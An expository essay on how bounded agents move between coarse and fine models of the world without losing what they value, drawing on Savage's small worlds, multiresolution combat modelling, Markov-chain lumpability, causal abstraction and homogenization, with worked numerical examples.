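# How Bounded Agents Can Choose Levels of Abstraction Without Losing What They Value

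## Why does a bounded agent need several levels of description, and how can its goals get lost?

A bounded agent is a decision-maker whose memory, time and computation are too limited to model its world in full. Every person, company and computer program that makes decisions is one. A household plans its heating by reading a thermostat, not by tracking the air molecules in its rooms. A driver crossing a country uses a road map that leaves out kerbs and house numbers, then changes to a street plan near the destination. Bounded agents usually use several simplified models because no single level of detail suits every decision they face. When an agent switches models, the new one may blur or leave out something it cares about that the old one showed clearly.

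A fine model describes a system in more detail than a coarse model of the same system. These terms are relative, so a street plan is fine compared with a road map but coarse compared with a surveyor's drawing. When people need a fixed standard, they choose a base model, which is the finest model they accept for judging the others, even if nobody ever solves it. A forecaster's base model might be the equations of air flow at every point in the atmosphere, which no computer solves at that resolution.

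### Why the world does not fit inside the agent

The theory of rational choice mostly started from agents without this limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what that theory lacks, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The standard Bayesian method starts with many complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that observations contradict, but Emmy has no room for even one. Computation is a problem too, since an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still work out their consequences only very approximately.

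A bigger computer would not necessarily solve this problem. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024), as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the value of every state. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalized this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They treat the agent as a finite automaton running inside an unbounded environment, much as a pattern of cells runs inside Conway's Game of Life, and prove that such an agent stays constrained whatever its capacity. The proof depends on the environment being unbounded, since a large enough agent could still represent everything in a small closed world.

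Ordinary decisions run into the shortage much sooner. Savage (1972) considered this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a founding text of decision theory first published in 1954. In his theory, a person compares every available plan across every possible state of the world and then chooses once and for all. He granted that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. People instead confine their attention to what he called small worlds and apply the theory there. He could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that no complete and sharply defined general principles for doing so exist.

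### Merging states, and filling them in again

The aggregation map is the rule that turns a fine state into a coarse one. Taking an average is such a rule, and so is turning a year of marks into one grade. Savage's example is a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, which can be in 2¹² = 4,096 states. Someone who cares only about the single brown egg can use a small world of two states, each standing for 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the dozen. In Savage's words, a small world comes about "by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright".

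Disaggregation goes the other way, filling in a fine state from a coarse one. The coarse state alone doesn't determine the fine one. For example, we can know that the brown egg is rotten without knowing whether the other eleven are. Inferring their condition requires more information, or an assumption such as that eggs from one box go bad together.

Whether the neglected distinctions matter depends on what the model is for. Engineers use the term "quantity of interest" for the particular number a model is meant to find, as opposed to the whole state. For a cook making an omelette, it is the number of good eggs. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) ties the term to decisions in its glossary, because people typically want the number to inform one. The glossary also cautions that a high level of detail does not by itself make a model's predictions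 accurate, so always choosing the most detailed model is not a safe rule, even when resources are unlimited.

An agent's goal can serve as a quantity of interest. It assigns a number to each state, and the agent wants that number to be high. But a goal has a wider scope than the quantity an engineer picks for one bridge or one forecast, because it applies to everything the agent does, including choices that nobody considered when choosing the coarse model.

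### The problem as "Embedded Agency" states it

Demski and Garrabrant list multi-level modelling among the open problems of their field. They describe an agent with several Bayes nets (networks of probabilistic dependence between variables) that represent the same world at different levels of accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent must rely mainly on the less accurate nets and decide how to switch to a more accurate one when needed. The levels don't line up perfectly, so the agent has to translate between them and may find that they flatly contradict each other. A contradiction can be harmless, since everyone understands a high-level model to be an approximation, or it can be a sign that one of the models needs revision. For example, if a hall thermostat shows a comfortable temperature while a pipe freezes in the back bedroom, a model of the house based on the thermostat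 needs revision, but the hall reading alone doesn't reveal this. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for any of this very well.

Levels of description may not form a single order from coarse to fine. A reader who commented on *Embedded World-Models*, the forum version of the same chapter, pointed out that one model might group people into families, another into organisations and a third into ideologies, and that none of these is finer than the others. *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) presents a decision theory with roughly this structure. The decision-maker makes a separate small world, with its own ordinary probabilities, for each group of related decisions. The theory requires all these local probabilities to come from one common rule for taking expectations. It therefore assumes that the small worlds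 are consistent with one another, and doesn't explain how an agent with limited computation would find the common rule.

### When a goal survives aggregation

How much of a goal a coarse model can keep has an exact answer. Write *x* for a fine state, π(*x*) for the coarse state that the aggregation map assigns to it, and *U*(*x*) for the value the agent places on *x*. A coarse version of the goal is a function *V* that gives one number to each coarse state. The goal survives exactly if some *V* satisfies

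*V*(π(*x*)) = *U*(*x*) for every fine state *x*.

Such a *V* exists if and only if *U* is constant on every group of fine states that the map merges. *V* assigns one number to each group, so *U* must have the same value for every state in the group. When it does, *V* can assign that value to the group.

Now suppose *U* varies within a group, from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*. For any number *v* the coarse goal gives the group, the distances from *v* to *a* and from *v* to *b* add up to at least *b* − *a*, so one of them is at least (*b* − *a*)/2. If *v* is the midpoint, both distances are exactly (*b* − *a*)/2. The best coarse goal therefore has a worst-case error of half the largest spread of *U* within any group. Numerical analysts call this kind of quantity the radius of information. No method that uses only the coarse data can guarantee a smaller error, because the data are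 identical for the two states at the ends of the spread.

An agent can lose track of its goal when it describes two rooms only by their mean temperature. Suppose the agent is a grower who needs hot rooms for drying herbs, and its goal is the number of rooms above 90 degrees Fahrenheit. In one fine state, both rooms are at 60 degrees; in another, one is at 20 and the other at 100. The mean is 60 in both states, so it doesn't distinguish the state with a hot room from the one without.

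| Temperatures | Mean | Hottest room | Rooms above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| (20, 100) | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | 100 | 2 |

The grower values one of the two states with mean 60 at 0 and the other at 1. Any goal defined on the mean must give them the same number, so it errs by at least 0.5 on one of them. A goal *V* defined on the mean can keep the error to 0.5 in every state. When the mean is 90 or less, at most one room is above 90, so the count is 0 or 1 and *V* can be set to 0.5. When the mean is higher, at least one room is above 90, so the count is 1 or 2 and *V* can be set to 1.5.

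A household that cares about the sum of the two temperatures loses nothing by recording only the mean, since the sum is always twice the mean. Recording only the highest temperature would serve someone who wants to know whether any room is above 90. It would still fail the grower, because (20, 100) and (100, 100) have the same highest temperature but differ in the count. Whether a goal survives depends on both the goal and the map, so an agent that changes its goal may have to change its map.

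An error in value matters when it changes a choice. If *V* is never wrong by more than ε, the state *V* ranks highest is worth at most 2ε less than the best state, because the agent may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. With ε = 0.5, the grower can lose a whole room. A grower who sees only the mean can't distinguish a heater setting that leads to (60, 60) from one that leads to (20, 100), and choosing between them by coin toss gives the useless one half the time.

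### Losses that the coarse model does not reveal

Judging a group of states by its worst case can be too pessimistic. An agent that knows how likely each fine-grained state is within a group can give the group its average value, and will then do well on average. Savage took this approach and found that it can fail in a subtler way.

Savage gives the example of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. In the simple analysis, each option leads to a certain enjoyment. But the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of any car depends on illness in the family and on inflation. So each "consequence" in the small world is really a gamble in the full world, which Savage calls the grand world.

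Suppose the convertible is worth 3 units more than nothing to Jones if the summer is dry and 1 unit more if it is wet, and he thinks the two equally likely. He prefers a ticket that wins the car in a dry summer, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, to one that wins it in a wet summer, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a small world where "convertible" is a single prize with a single value, only the probabilities can account for that preference, so the probability of a dry summer comes out at 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = ¾, although Jones's real estimate is ½. Savage called a small world of this sort a pseudo-microcosm. It can satisfy all his postulates of consistent choice (given a rich enough supply of other events) and still have probabilities or utilities that disagree with those of the grand world.

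Checking the small world for consistency would not uncover the mistake, because the postulate that could expose it holds automatically when there are only two prizes. Adding a third prize, such as cash that is worth the same in any weather, might uncover it. With cash as the prize, Jones would be indifferent between a dry ticket and a wet one, which implies a probability of ½. This conflicts with the ¾ and violates the postulate.

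A coarse model can also remove an action from the agent's options, even if the agent values every state correctly. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a small example about content moderation. Five people form a network of two extremists, one connector and two moderates. Polarisation spreads along the links, sanctions reduce it, and resentment at sanctions fades slowly. The best policy is to sanction only the two extremists, which has a long-run value of −0.634. Suppose the agent's model merges the extremists and the connector into one unit. In this framework, an agent must treat everyone in a merged unit the same way, so it can no longer choose that policy and instead sanctions all three, at −0.955, a loss of about 0.32. The planner still predicts with the true dynamics and scores outcomes with the correct welfare function, so the loss comes from the restriction on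 its actions, which the survival condition does not cover. The size of the loss means little because the example is a toy with hand-picked parts.

An agent that keeps all five people distinct can still choose wrongly if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Kanwal and colleagues also ran the full network with a planner that looks only two steps ahead. It prefers to sanction all three, because the backlash comes later, while a planner that looks ten steps ahead chooses correctly. Detail and foresight use the same limited resources. Under the simplest version of their cost model, an agent that tracks twice as many people and links can look at most about half as far ahead. An agent with one fixed level of detail will therefore have too little detail or too little foresight for some decisions, which is a good part of the reason for having several levels.

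### Three problems that are easy to run together

One problem is choosing which level to use. The grower with a hall thermostat has to decide whether to walk round and read the thermometer in each room. The walk takes time, and the grower cannot tell from the mean temperature alone whether it would be worthwhile. An agent needs to estimate how far off the coarse model is for its purpose, with less work than using the fine model would take.

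An agent that chooses the right level still has to keep quantities consistent between levels. If the grower uses the mean temperature overnight and separate room temperatures by day, each morning's room temperatures must average to the night model's final mean. Many pairs of temperatures meet that condition. If one room is hot, filling in (60, 60) because it is the simplest guess would reduce the grower's count of hot rooms to zero, although nothing in the building had changed.

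An agent's goal can also get lost when the terms that define it change. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, such as those with tables and chairs in them, and that this protects our values when our knowledge of the low level shifts radically. A goal defined on coarse states does carry over to a finer model if the aggregation map is known, because the agent can give each fine state the value of its coarse state. A physicist who comes to think of heat as molecular motion can still count rooms above 90 degrees, because there is a rule for computing temperature from the motion. But sometimes a better model contains nothing that corresponds to what the agent valued. This is called an ontological crisis (an ontology is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world). The agent then has no group over which to take a spread,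 and no map from which to compute one. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high level itself shifts radically.

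## When do a coarse and a fine model agree?

A household can predict tomorrow morning's mean indoor temperature from tonight's mean. A building engineer could simulate the air in every room overnight and then take the average. If the two predictions match no matter what the rooms are like tonight, the household can ignore the individual rooms when predicting the mean.

Modellers often draw this comparison as a square with a fine state *x* at one corner. One route along its sides runs the fine model and then aggregates the result. The other route aggregates *x* and then runs the coarse model. Write *F* for the fine model's prediction, *G* for the coarse model's and π for the aggregation map. The two routes end at the same place if

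π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(π(*x*)).

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, needed such a test because military simulations range from single tanks to whole campaigns. In *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, Davis and Bigelow (1998) use "multiresolution modelling" for building one model, or a family of models, that describes the same phenomena at several levels of detail. They start by defining two models as weakly consistent if both routes give the same coarse final state. The models are strongly consistent if filling in the detail of the coarse result also recovers the fine model's final state, so that δ(*G*(π(*x*))) = *F*(*x*), where δ is the rule for filling in detail (disaggregation).

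Strong consistency is possible when the detail that aggregation throws away has no effect on the outcome. Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, give the example of a carrier battle group that sails to a new location and takes up battle positions. Where each ship ends up may depend on local conditions and naval doctrine rather than on where it started. A modeller who knows the doctrine can then place the ships correctly from the coarse state alone. Davis and Zeigler expect strong consistency to fail in most other cases.

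### Close enough for what?

Davis and Bigelow think these definitions set the wrong test, because people rarely use the whole final state of a simulation. They read off a number, look at a graph or rank some options. In the revised definition, two models are weakly consistent if the processed results of the two routes differ too little to matter in the application. Strong consistency changes in the same way, but compares detailed results. The processing step picks out the quantity the user cares about, so two models can be consistent for one user and inconsistent for another.

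How much the two models must agree on depends on which of two standards the user adopts. By the analyst's standard, a simplification is acceptable if it leaves the study's conclusion unchanged. The simulationist wants a virtual world in which people can fight all kinds of battles, including ones its builders didn't have in mind, so the model has to be realistic in every important respect. Davis and Bigelow regard both standards as legitimate and blame many disputes about aggregation on people confusing them. A household deciding whether to leave the heating on tonight can use the analyst's standard. An agent whose goal applies to choices it hasn't yet faced is closer to the simulationist, because it can't list in advance which conclusions must stay the same.

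A coarse model often predicts an average over many cases, so we should not expect a single run of a detailed model with random events to match it. Davis and Zeigler suggest comparing the coarse prediction with an average over many runs of the detailed model.

### The same battle at several resolutions

Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993), in *Experiments in Variable-Resolution Combat Modeling*, ran one hypothetical battle through several models. In it, 99 tanks advance across flat ground towards 33 defending tanks. The defenders can hit targets up to 4 km away, but the attackers have to come within 3 km. The most detailed model simulates every shot and decides each hit at random. When the attackers advanced at 30 km/h, the defenders won all 30 runs. The attackers take about four minutes to cross the kilometre where they can't shoot back, and in that time the 33 defenders, each firing 6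 shots a minute, fire 792 shots. One shot in eight kills a tank, which is enough to destroy all 99 attackers. At 45 km/h the defenders won 24 runs and the attackers 6, and at higher speeds the attackers had the advantage.

A coarser model tracked companies of tanks and used average loss rates instead of chance. It agreed with the detailed model at low speeds but favoured the defenders far too much at high ones. Most of the difference came from leaving out the flight time of the shells. In the detailed model, a shell takes about three seconds to arrive, and tanks meanwhile waste shots on targets that are about to be destroyed. Hillestad and colleagues found that, at 45 km/h, the coarse model matched the detailed one most closely when they cut its rate of fire from 6 shots a minute to 4. They had no guarantee that this correction would work at any other speed.

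At 45 km/h, the defenders won when the coarse model tracked companies, but the attackers won when it merged all their tanks into a single regiment. The regiment comes into range all at once, whereas the companies arrive a few at a time, so the defenders can deal with them in turn. For battalions, which are between companies and regiments in size, the researchers tried to correct the error by letting only part of each attacking battalion fire. Two of every three companies were in front, so 67% seemed the natural figure, but 75% worked better. The researchers concluded that they did not yet know how to scale results from one resolution to another.

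They also fitted a still simpler model, in which each side loses tanks at a constant rate per enemy tank, to the start and end of the company-level battle. It gave the right number of survivors but was off by about 20 attacking tanks halfway through. The model is good enough for an analyst who needs only the outcome, but it would mislead someone who later wanted to know what happens if reinforcements arrive midway. Fitting separate rates for the periods before and after the attackers could return fire removed much of the error.

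### When the finer model is wrong

The experiments treated the most detailed model as the base model, the standard for judging the others. Davis and Bigelow argue that this is often a mistake, because a detailed model can leave out things that a coarse one includes. For example, a real commander who is losing badly will usually withdraw, but many detailed combat simulations have no commanders, only a script that fixes where units go and when they fight. If the script doesn't provide for a retreat, the units fight to the end, and averaging over the individual tanks produces a coarse model that also omits the decision to withdraw.

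Bigelow had met the problem in logistics, when estimating the US Air Force's budget for repairable aircraft parts. A detailed model handled perhaps 99% of the parts adequately, and managers dealt with the exceptions by hand. But adding up the model's estimates gave a completely wrong budget, because the exceptions largely determined the total. Managers usually solved a problem with a part by buying more of it, and many parts became exceptions during the two or three years between setting the budget and receiving the parts.

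Davis and Bigelow's best-known example is traffic in Albuquerque. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory first simulated the city's traffic in great detail on very powerful computers, but the results were very poor. They started again with cars that followed a few simple rules, such as speeding up when the car ahead pulls away and slowing down when it gets too close. This version was easy to calibrate to the city's observed traffic patterns.

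The example supports a narrower claim than "coarse models can beat fine ones". Davis and Bigelow heard the story from the researchers and give no error figures. The simple model still simulated individual cars but dropped most of the facts about each car and driver, so it is stronger evidence against useless detail than for large aggregates. And a model calibrated to today's traffic may still be wrong about what happens when a bridge closes.

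Their remedy is to calibrate models at different levels against each other, using the evidence available at each level. Davis and Zeigler describe a design that makes this easier, a tree in which each coarse variable is calculated from finer ones. For instance, a ship's chance of surviving a missile attack depends on the number of missiles, the share that leak through its defences and how vulnerable the ship is. A user can enter the leakage rate directly or calculate it from the performance of radars and interceptors. The two levels are consistent if the rate entered directly is a suitable average of the calculated rates over the relevant circumstances. Few real systems fit such a tree, because processes in different branches affect each other. Connecting models that were not designed to fit together is harder still. Davis (1993) warns in *An Introduction to Variable-Resolution Modeling and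 Cross-Resolution Model Connection* that such combinations may run and still be difficult to understand.

### The exact condition for merging states

For one important class of models, mathematicians know exactly when the two routes around the square agree. A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a modeller sorts the states into groups and records only which group the system is in. The theorem, due to Kemeny and Snell, appears in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016). The groups form a Markov chain of their own, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if, for every pair of groups *A* and *B*,

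the total probability of moving from *x* into *B* is the same for every state *x* in *A*.

A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable. In one of Kemeny and Snell's examples, the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. The chance of sun the next day is the same after rain as after snow, so a forecaster can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and predict bad weather just as accurately.

Most groupings fail the condition. Suppose a modeller merges states *a* and *b*, which move to a state *c* with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. If the system is in *a* with probability *p*, given that it is somewhere in the group, then its chance of moving to *c* is

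0.1*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 − 0.2*p*.

This can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and the coarse model doesn't record *p*.

Measuring *p* once doesn't work either. Suppose a system is equally likely to start in *a* or *b* and never moves between them. Its chance of leaving the group on the first step is 0.2. Systems in *b* leave faster, so those that remain are increasingly likely to be in *a*, and the chance of leaving falls to 0.1875 on the second step and keeps falling towards 0.1. A coarse model with a fixed chance of 0.2 predicts that 11% of systems will still be in the group after ten steps, but the true figure is 19%. To predict correctly, the model would have to vary the chance of leaving with how long the system had been in the group, but a Markov chain's transition probabilities are supposed to depend only on the current state.

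Some groupings that fail the condition still work for particular starting probabilities. This property is called weak lumping, and *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) distinguishes it from the strong version above. Suppose that whenever the system stays in the group or enters it, it lands in *a* or *b* with equal probability. If it also starts that way, *p* is always ½ and the chance of leaving is always 0.2. But if an agent deliberately puts the system in *b*, the chance of leaving on the next step is 0.3, so the coarse model is right only as long as nobody disturbs the equal split between *a* and *b*.

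Lumpability requires every state in a group to have the same probability of moving to each group, much as the condition for a goal to survive aggregation required every state in a group to have the same value. A grouping can meet one condition and fail the other. Merging rain and snow makes forecasts of bad weather no less accurate, but it hides a difference that matters to a skier, who wants snow. Research on state abstraction for planning therefore adds rewards and actions to lumpability.

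### Agreement when the agent acts

An agent chooses actions by their effects, so its coarse model needs to be right about what happens when the agent changes something, as well as what happens when it only watches. Suppose that for years a low reading on the hall thermostat has been followed by a frozen pipe in the back bedroom, because cold weather causes both. The reading is a good predictor, but if the household puts a heater under the thermostat, the reading goes up and the pipe still freezes.

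Causal models represent this difference. A structural equation model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of other variables and outside influences. To model an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and works out the consequences. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use this to extend the square. Besides the map π on states, they require a map ω that turns each fine intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention *i*, both routes give the same probabilities:

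intervene with *i* in the fine model and aggregate = intervene with ω(*i*) in the coarse model.

The map ω must cover every coarse intervention, so that each can be carried out in at least one way. It must also preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. If someone can remove one light bulb and then a second without undoing anything, the matching coarse interventions must not contradict each other.

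Averages sometimes meet the definition. Suppose each unit of output from one heater warms two rooms by 3 degrees and 1 degree, and each unit from a second heater warms them by 0 and 4. Each heater adds 4 degrees in total per unit, so the mean room temperature rises by 4 degrees for each unit of mean output, however the output is divided between the heaters. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the second heater added only 2 degrees in total, the same mean output could produce different mean temperatures, so "raise the mean output" would no longer have a definite effect.

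Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that an exact transformation can hold between unrelated models. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has only one possible set of outside conditions, then any two models are exact transformations of each other. Their own definition has to hold for all outside conditions, and the modeller can't choose ω freely. ω maps a fine intervention to a coarse one only if the fine states that the first leaves possible aggregate to exactly the coarse states that the second leaves possible. Some fine interventions therefore have no coarse counterpart. In one example, a campaign tries to influence 99 voters with advertisements, and the coarse model records only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but making voter 3 vote yes doesn't correspond to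 setting any group's total.

An intervention on a coarse variable, such as total blood cholesterol, can be ambiguous. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the reverse. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the total into its two main components, LDL and HDL cholesterol. They cite the American Heart Association's account, in which LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

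Suppose each unit of LDL adds 1 to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" then changes the score by +10 or −10, depending on whether the diet raises LDL or HDL, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 10 for one of the diets. More data on the total won't reduce this error, even though the total may be a useful predictor among people whose diets nobody has changed. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but the effects of interventions fit neither a model in which the total causes the disease nor one in which the disease causes the total. An agent that wants to lower the risk has to keep LDL and HDL separate.

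Most useful coarse models are only approximately right about interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the error by comparing the coarse model's result with the fine model's result translated into coarse terms. The error is the largest distance between the two across every allowed intervention and every set of outside conditions. If it is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives the exact case. The user chooses how to measure distance and can ignore variables that don't matter for the purpose, much as Davis and Bigelow compare only processed results.

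A small error in the fine model can become large after aggregation. In a 50–49 election, a model of the 99 voters that gets one of the winner's votes wrong will predict the wrong winner, even if it gets the other 98 votes right. Beckers and colleagues therefore multiply the fine model's error by the largest factor by which aggregation can magnify it.

Taking the worst case can also be too strict. Someone could set a room's mean temperature to 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't normally work that way. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller weight each fine intervention by how likely the coarse one is to be carried out that way, and average the error with those weights. If the heater has a fan that circulates the air, nearly all the weight goes to even temperatures and the coarse model has a low average error. The weights describe that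 heater, so a household that replaces it with a radiator in one corner has to estimate them again.

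## How is a coarse model derived from a fine one?

Hillestad and colleagues had to correct their coarse combat model by trial and error. For some physical systems, modellers can instead derive the coarse model from the fine one and put a bound on its error. They can do this if they know the fine model's equations and the fine detail varies over lengths much shorter than the system as a whole. The method is called homogenization because it replaces a material that varies from place to place with a uniform one that behaves the same way on a large scale.

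One example is a bar made of thin layers of equal thickness, stacked along its length. The layers alternate between a material with heat conductivity 1 and one with conductivity 9. Heat flows from one end of the bar to the other, so it crosses every layer. In each layer, the flux (the heat that crosses a unit of area per unit of time) equals the conductivity times the gradient (the fall in temperature per unit of length).

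In a steady state the same flux *q* crosses every layer of the bar, since otherwise heat would build up somewhere. The gradient is then *q* in the poor conductor, which has conductivity 1, and *q*/9 in the good one, which has conductivity 9, so the mean gradient is 5*q*/9. For a mean gradient of 1, the flux must be 9/5 = 1.8, and the local gradients are 1.8 and 0.2. The effective conductivity of the bar is therefore 1.8, the harmonic mean of 1 and 9 (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). A uniform bar with the average conductivity, 5, would carry far too much heat.

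If heat flowed along the layers instead of across them, every layer would have the same gradient and the effective conductivity would be 5. The coarse material therefore conducts better along the layers than across them, although neither ingredient conducts better in one direction than in another. *Analytical And Numerical Approximation of Effective Diffusivities in The Cytoplasm* (2010) uses both results for molecules that diffuse through layers of water and fat inside a cell. TU Delft's *Key concepts*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the two formulas as the lower and upper bounds on the effective property of a mixture. If we know only that a material is half one ingredient and half the other, its conductivity could be anywhere between 1.8 and 5, and narrowing that range requires knowing how they are arranged.

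### The two-scale expansion

The bar is easy because heat has only one route through it. Homogenization also works where there is no such shortcut, and Neukamm (2017), in *An introduction to the qualitative and quantitative theory of homogenization*, goes through it first in one dimension. Let ε now stand for the length of one repeating unit (here a pair of layers) divided by the length of the bar. If a source *f* heats the bar, its temperature *u* satisfies

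−(*a*(*x*/ε) *u*′)′ = *f*,

where *a* is the conductivity, which repeats with every unit, and a prime means the rate of change along the bar.

The derivation gives each point two coordinates. One is its position *x* in the bar, and the other is *y* = *x*/ε, which runs from 0 to 1 across each unit. The modeller then assumes that the temperature is a smooth part plus ever smaller corrections:

*u* = *u*₀(*x*, *y*) + ε*u*₁(*x*, *y*) + ε²*u*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

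A rate of change along the bar now has two parts, one from *x* and one from *y*, and the part from *y* is multiplied by 1/ε. Substituting the series into the equation produces terms in 1/ε², terms in 1/ε, terms without ε, and so on. The terms with the same power of ε must balance separately for the equation to hold for every small ε.

The terms in 1/ε² imply that *u*₀ doesn't depend on *y*, so the main part of the temperature has no ripple from the layers. The terms in 1/ε imply that *u*₁ = φ(*y*)*u*₀′(*x*), where φ repeats with every unit and satisfies

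(*a*(*y*)(1 + φ′(*y*)))′ = 0.

This equation is the cell problem, and its solution φ is the corrector. The cell problem covers only one unit of the material and doesn't involve the heat source or the length of the bar, so a modeller can solve it once and use the answer for any bar made of the same layers. Averaging the terms without ε over a unit then gives the coarse model:

−*a*₀*u*₀″ = *f*, where *a*₀ is the mean of *a*(1 + φ′).

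In the layered bar, the cell problem makes *a*(1 + φ′) equal to a constant, *a*₀, so φ′ = *a*₀/*a* − 1. Since φ returns to its starting value after each unit, φ′ must average zero, which again gives *a*₀ = 1.8. φ therefore rises from 0 to 0.4 in the poor conductor, with slope 0.8, and falls back to 0 in the good one, with slope −0.8.

The correction to the temperature, εφ*u*₀′, is at most 0.4ε times the coarse gradient, so it vanishes as the layers get thinner. The correction to the gradient doesn't vanish, because differentiating φ(*x*/ε) brings out a factor of 1/ε, which cancels the ε in front. However thin the layers are, the local gradient is 80% above or below the coarse one. For smoothly varying conductivities, Neukamm proves that the error in the temperature is at most a constant times ε, and that the coarse gradient is right only on average unless the corrector is added.

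In two or three dimensions, the cell problem usually has to be solved by computer. *Multiscale Modelling and Inverse Problems* (Nolen, Pavliotis and Stuart, 2010) applies the method to groundwater seeping through rock of varying permeability. The effective permeability is the average of the local permeability plus a term from the cell problem, and it equals the plain average only in trivial cases.

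### How fine must the detail be?

The expansion relies on scale separation, meaning that the fine detail varies over much shorter lengths than the coarse behaviour. TU Delft's textbook requires these lengths to differ by more than three orders of magnitude. *Homogenization Methods and Multiscale Modeling* (Geers, Kouznetsova and colleagues, 2017) gives no number, but requires the detail to be smaller than the sample used to represent it, and the sample to be much smaller than the distance over which the coarse deformation varies. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the object, so a metre-long bar with millimetre layers can fail it when heated by a flame two millimetres wide.

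The separation needed depends on the quantity of interest. Suppose the layered bar has length 1, a uniform heat source of strength 1, and both ends held at temperature 0. The coarse model gives a temperature of *x*(1 − *x*)/3.6, which peaks at 0.069 in the middle. (With a conductivity of 5, the peak would be only 0.025.) If the bar has just one pair of layers, solving the fine equation gives a peak of 0.045, so the coarse figure is 54% too high. With ten pairs, the coarse peak is right to within 0.1%, which is far better than one would expect from a rule of three orders of magnitude.

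The coarse model is much less accurate near the end of the same ten-pair bar. If the first layer is a poor conductor, the temperature at its inner edge is 0.0228, but the coarse model gives 0.0132. Adding the corrector brings the estimate to 0.0232. Someone can therefore ignore the layers when estimating how hot the bar gets, but needs to account for them when predicting what a sensor near the end will read.

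### Which quantities survive?

The coarse model should also account correctly for energy. Engineers test this with the Hill–Mandel condition, named after Rodney Hill and Jean Mandel. In mechanics, it requires the average work done inside a small sample of the fine material to equal the work done at the matching point of the coarse model. For heat, as Geers and colleagues explain, the corresponding product is flux times gradient:

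mean of (flux × gradient) = mean flux × mean gradient.

The product is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 in the poor conductor and 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 in the good one. These average 1.8, and the mean flux times the mean gradient is also 1.8 × 1 = 1.8. (If the bar carried electric current instead of heat, this would be the power it turns into heat per unit of volume.)

An average of products doesn't usually equal the product of the averages, so the equality needs justification. The local gradient is *G* + *w*′, where *G* is the mean gradient and *w* is the ripple in temperature. The mean product of flux and gradient is then *G* times the mean flux, plus the mean product of flux and *w*′. In the bar, the flux is constant and *w* has the same value at both ends of a unit, so the last term is zero. In two or three dimensions the flux varies, but because heat is conserved, the extra term depends only on conditions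 at the sample's boundary, which engineers choose so that the term is zero.

A coarse model can satisfy the Hill–Mandel condition and still be wrong. Suppose a modeller assumes that the gradient is 1 in every layer. The fluxes are then 1 and 9, and the condition holds because both sides of the equation equal 5. But the effective conductivity is wrong, because 9 units of heat would arrive at a boundary between layers and only 1 could leave. The condition requires the coarse model to match the fine solution in energy, so the modeller still has to get the fine solution right.

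Even a correct coarse bar keeps some quantities and loses others. With a mean gradient of 1, the two models compare as follows.

| Quantity | Layered bar | Coarse bar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Flux | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mean of flux × gradient | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Highest gradient | 1.8 | 1 |
| Mean of the squared gradient | 1.64 | 1 |

An agent that pays for heat loss or energy can safely use the coarse model of the bar. But suppose the poor conductor cracks when its temperature gradient reaches 1.5. The coarse model gives a gradient of 1, which is below this limit, but the gradient in every poorly conducting layer is actually 1.8. Making the layers thinner would not lower it.

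The coarse model is inaccurate for quantities that depend on the ripple in the gradient, because that ripple doesn't shrink as the layers get thinner. When the layers are thin, the model gets the bar's peak temperature almost exactly right, but it gets the mean of the squared gradient wrong by more than a third. Whether a quantity is an average or a peak therefore doesn't determine whether the coarse model gets it right.

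Less obviously, the coarse model also preserves the path of a pollutant in groundwater. Nolen and colleagues prove that, as ε shrinks, the path predicted from the effective permeability converges to the path through the detailed rock. Their proof assumes a repeating region and random diffusion that weakens along with ε. The water's local speed always differs from the coarse speed, but the differences average out as the pollutant moves, so predicting when it will reach a well doesn't require the detail.

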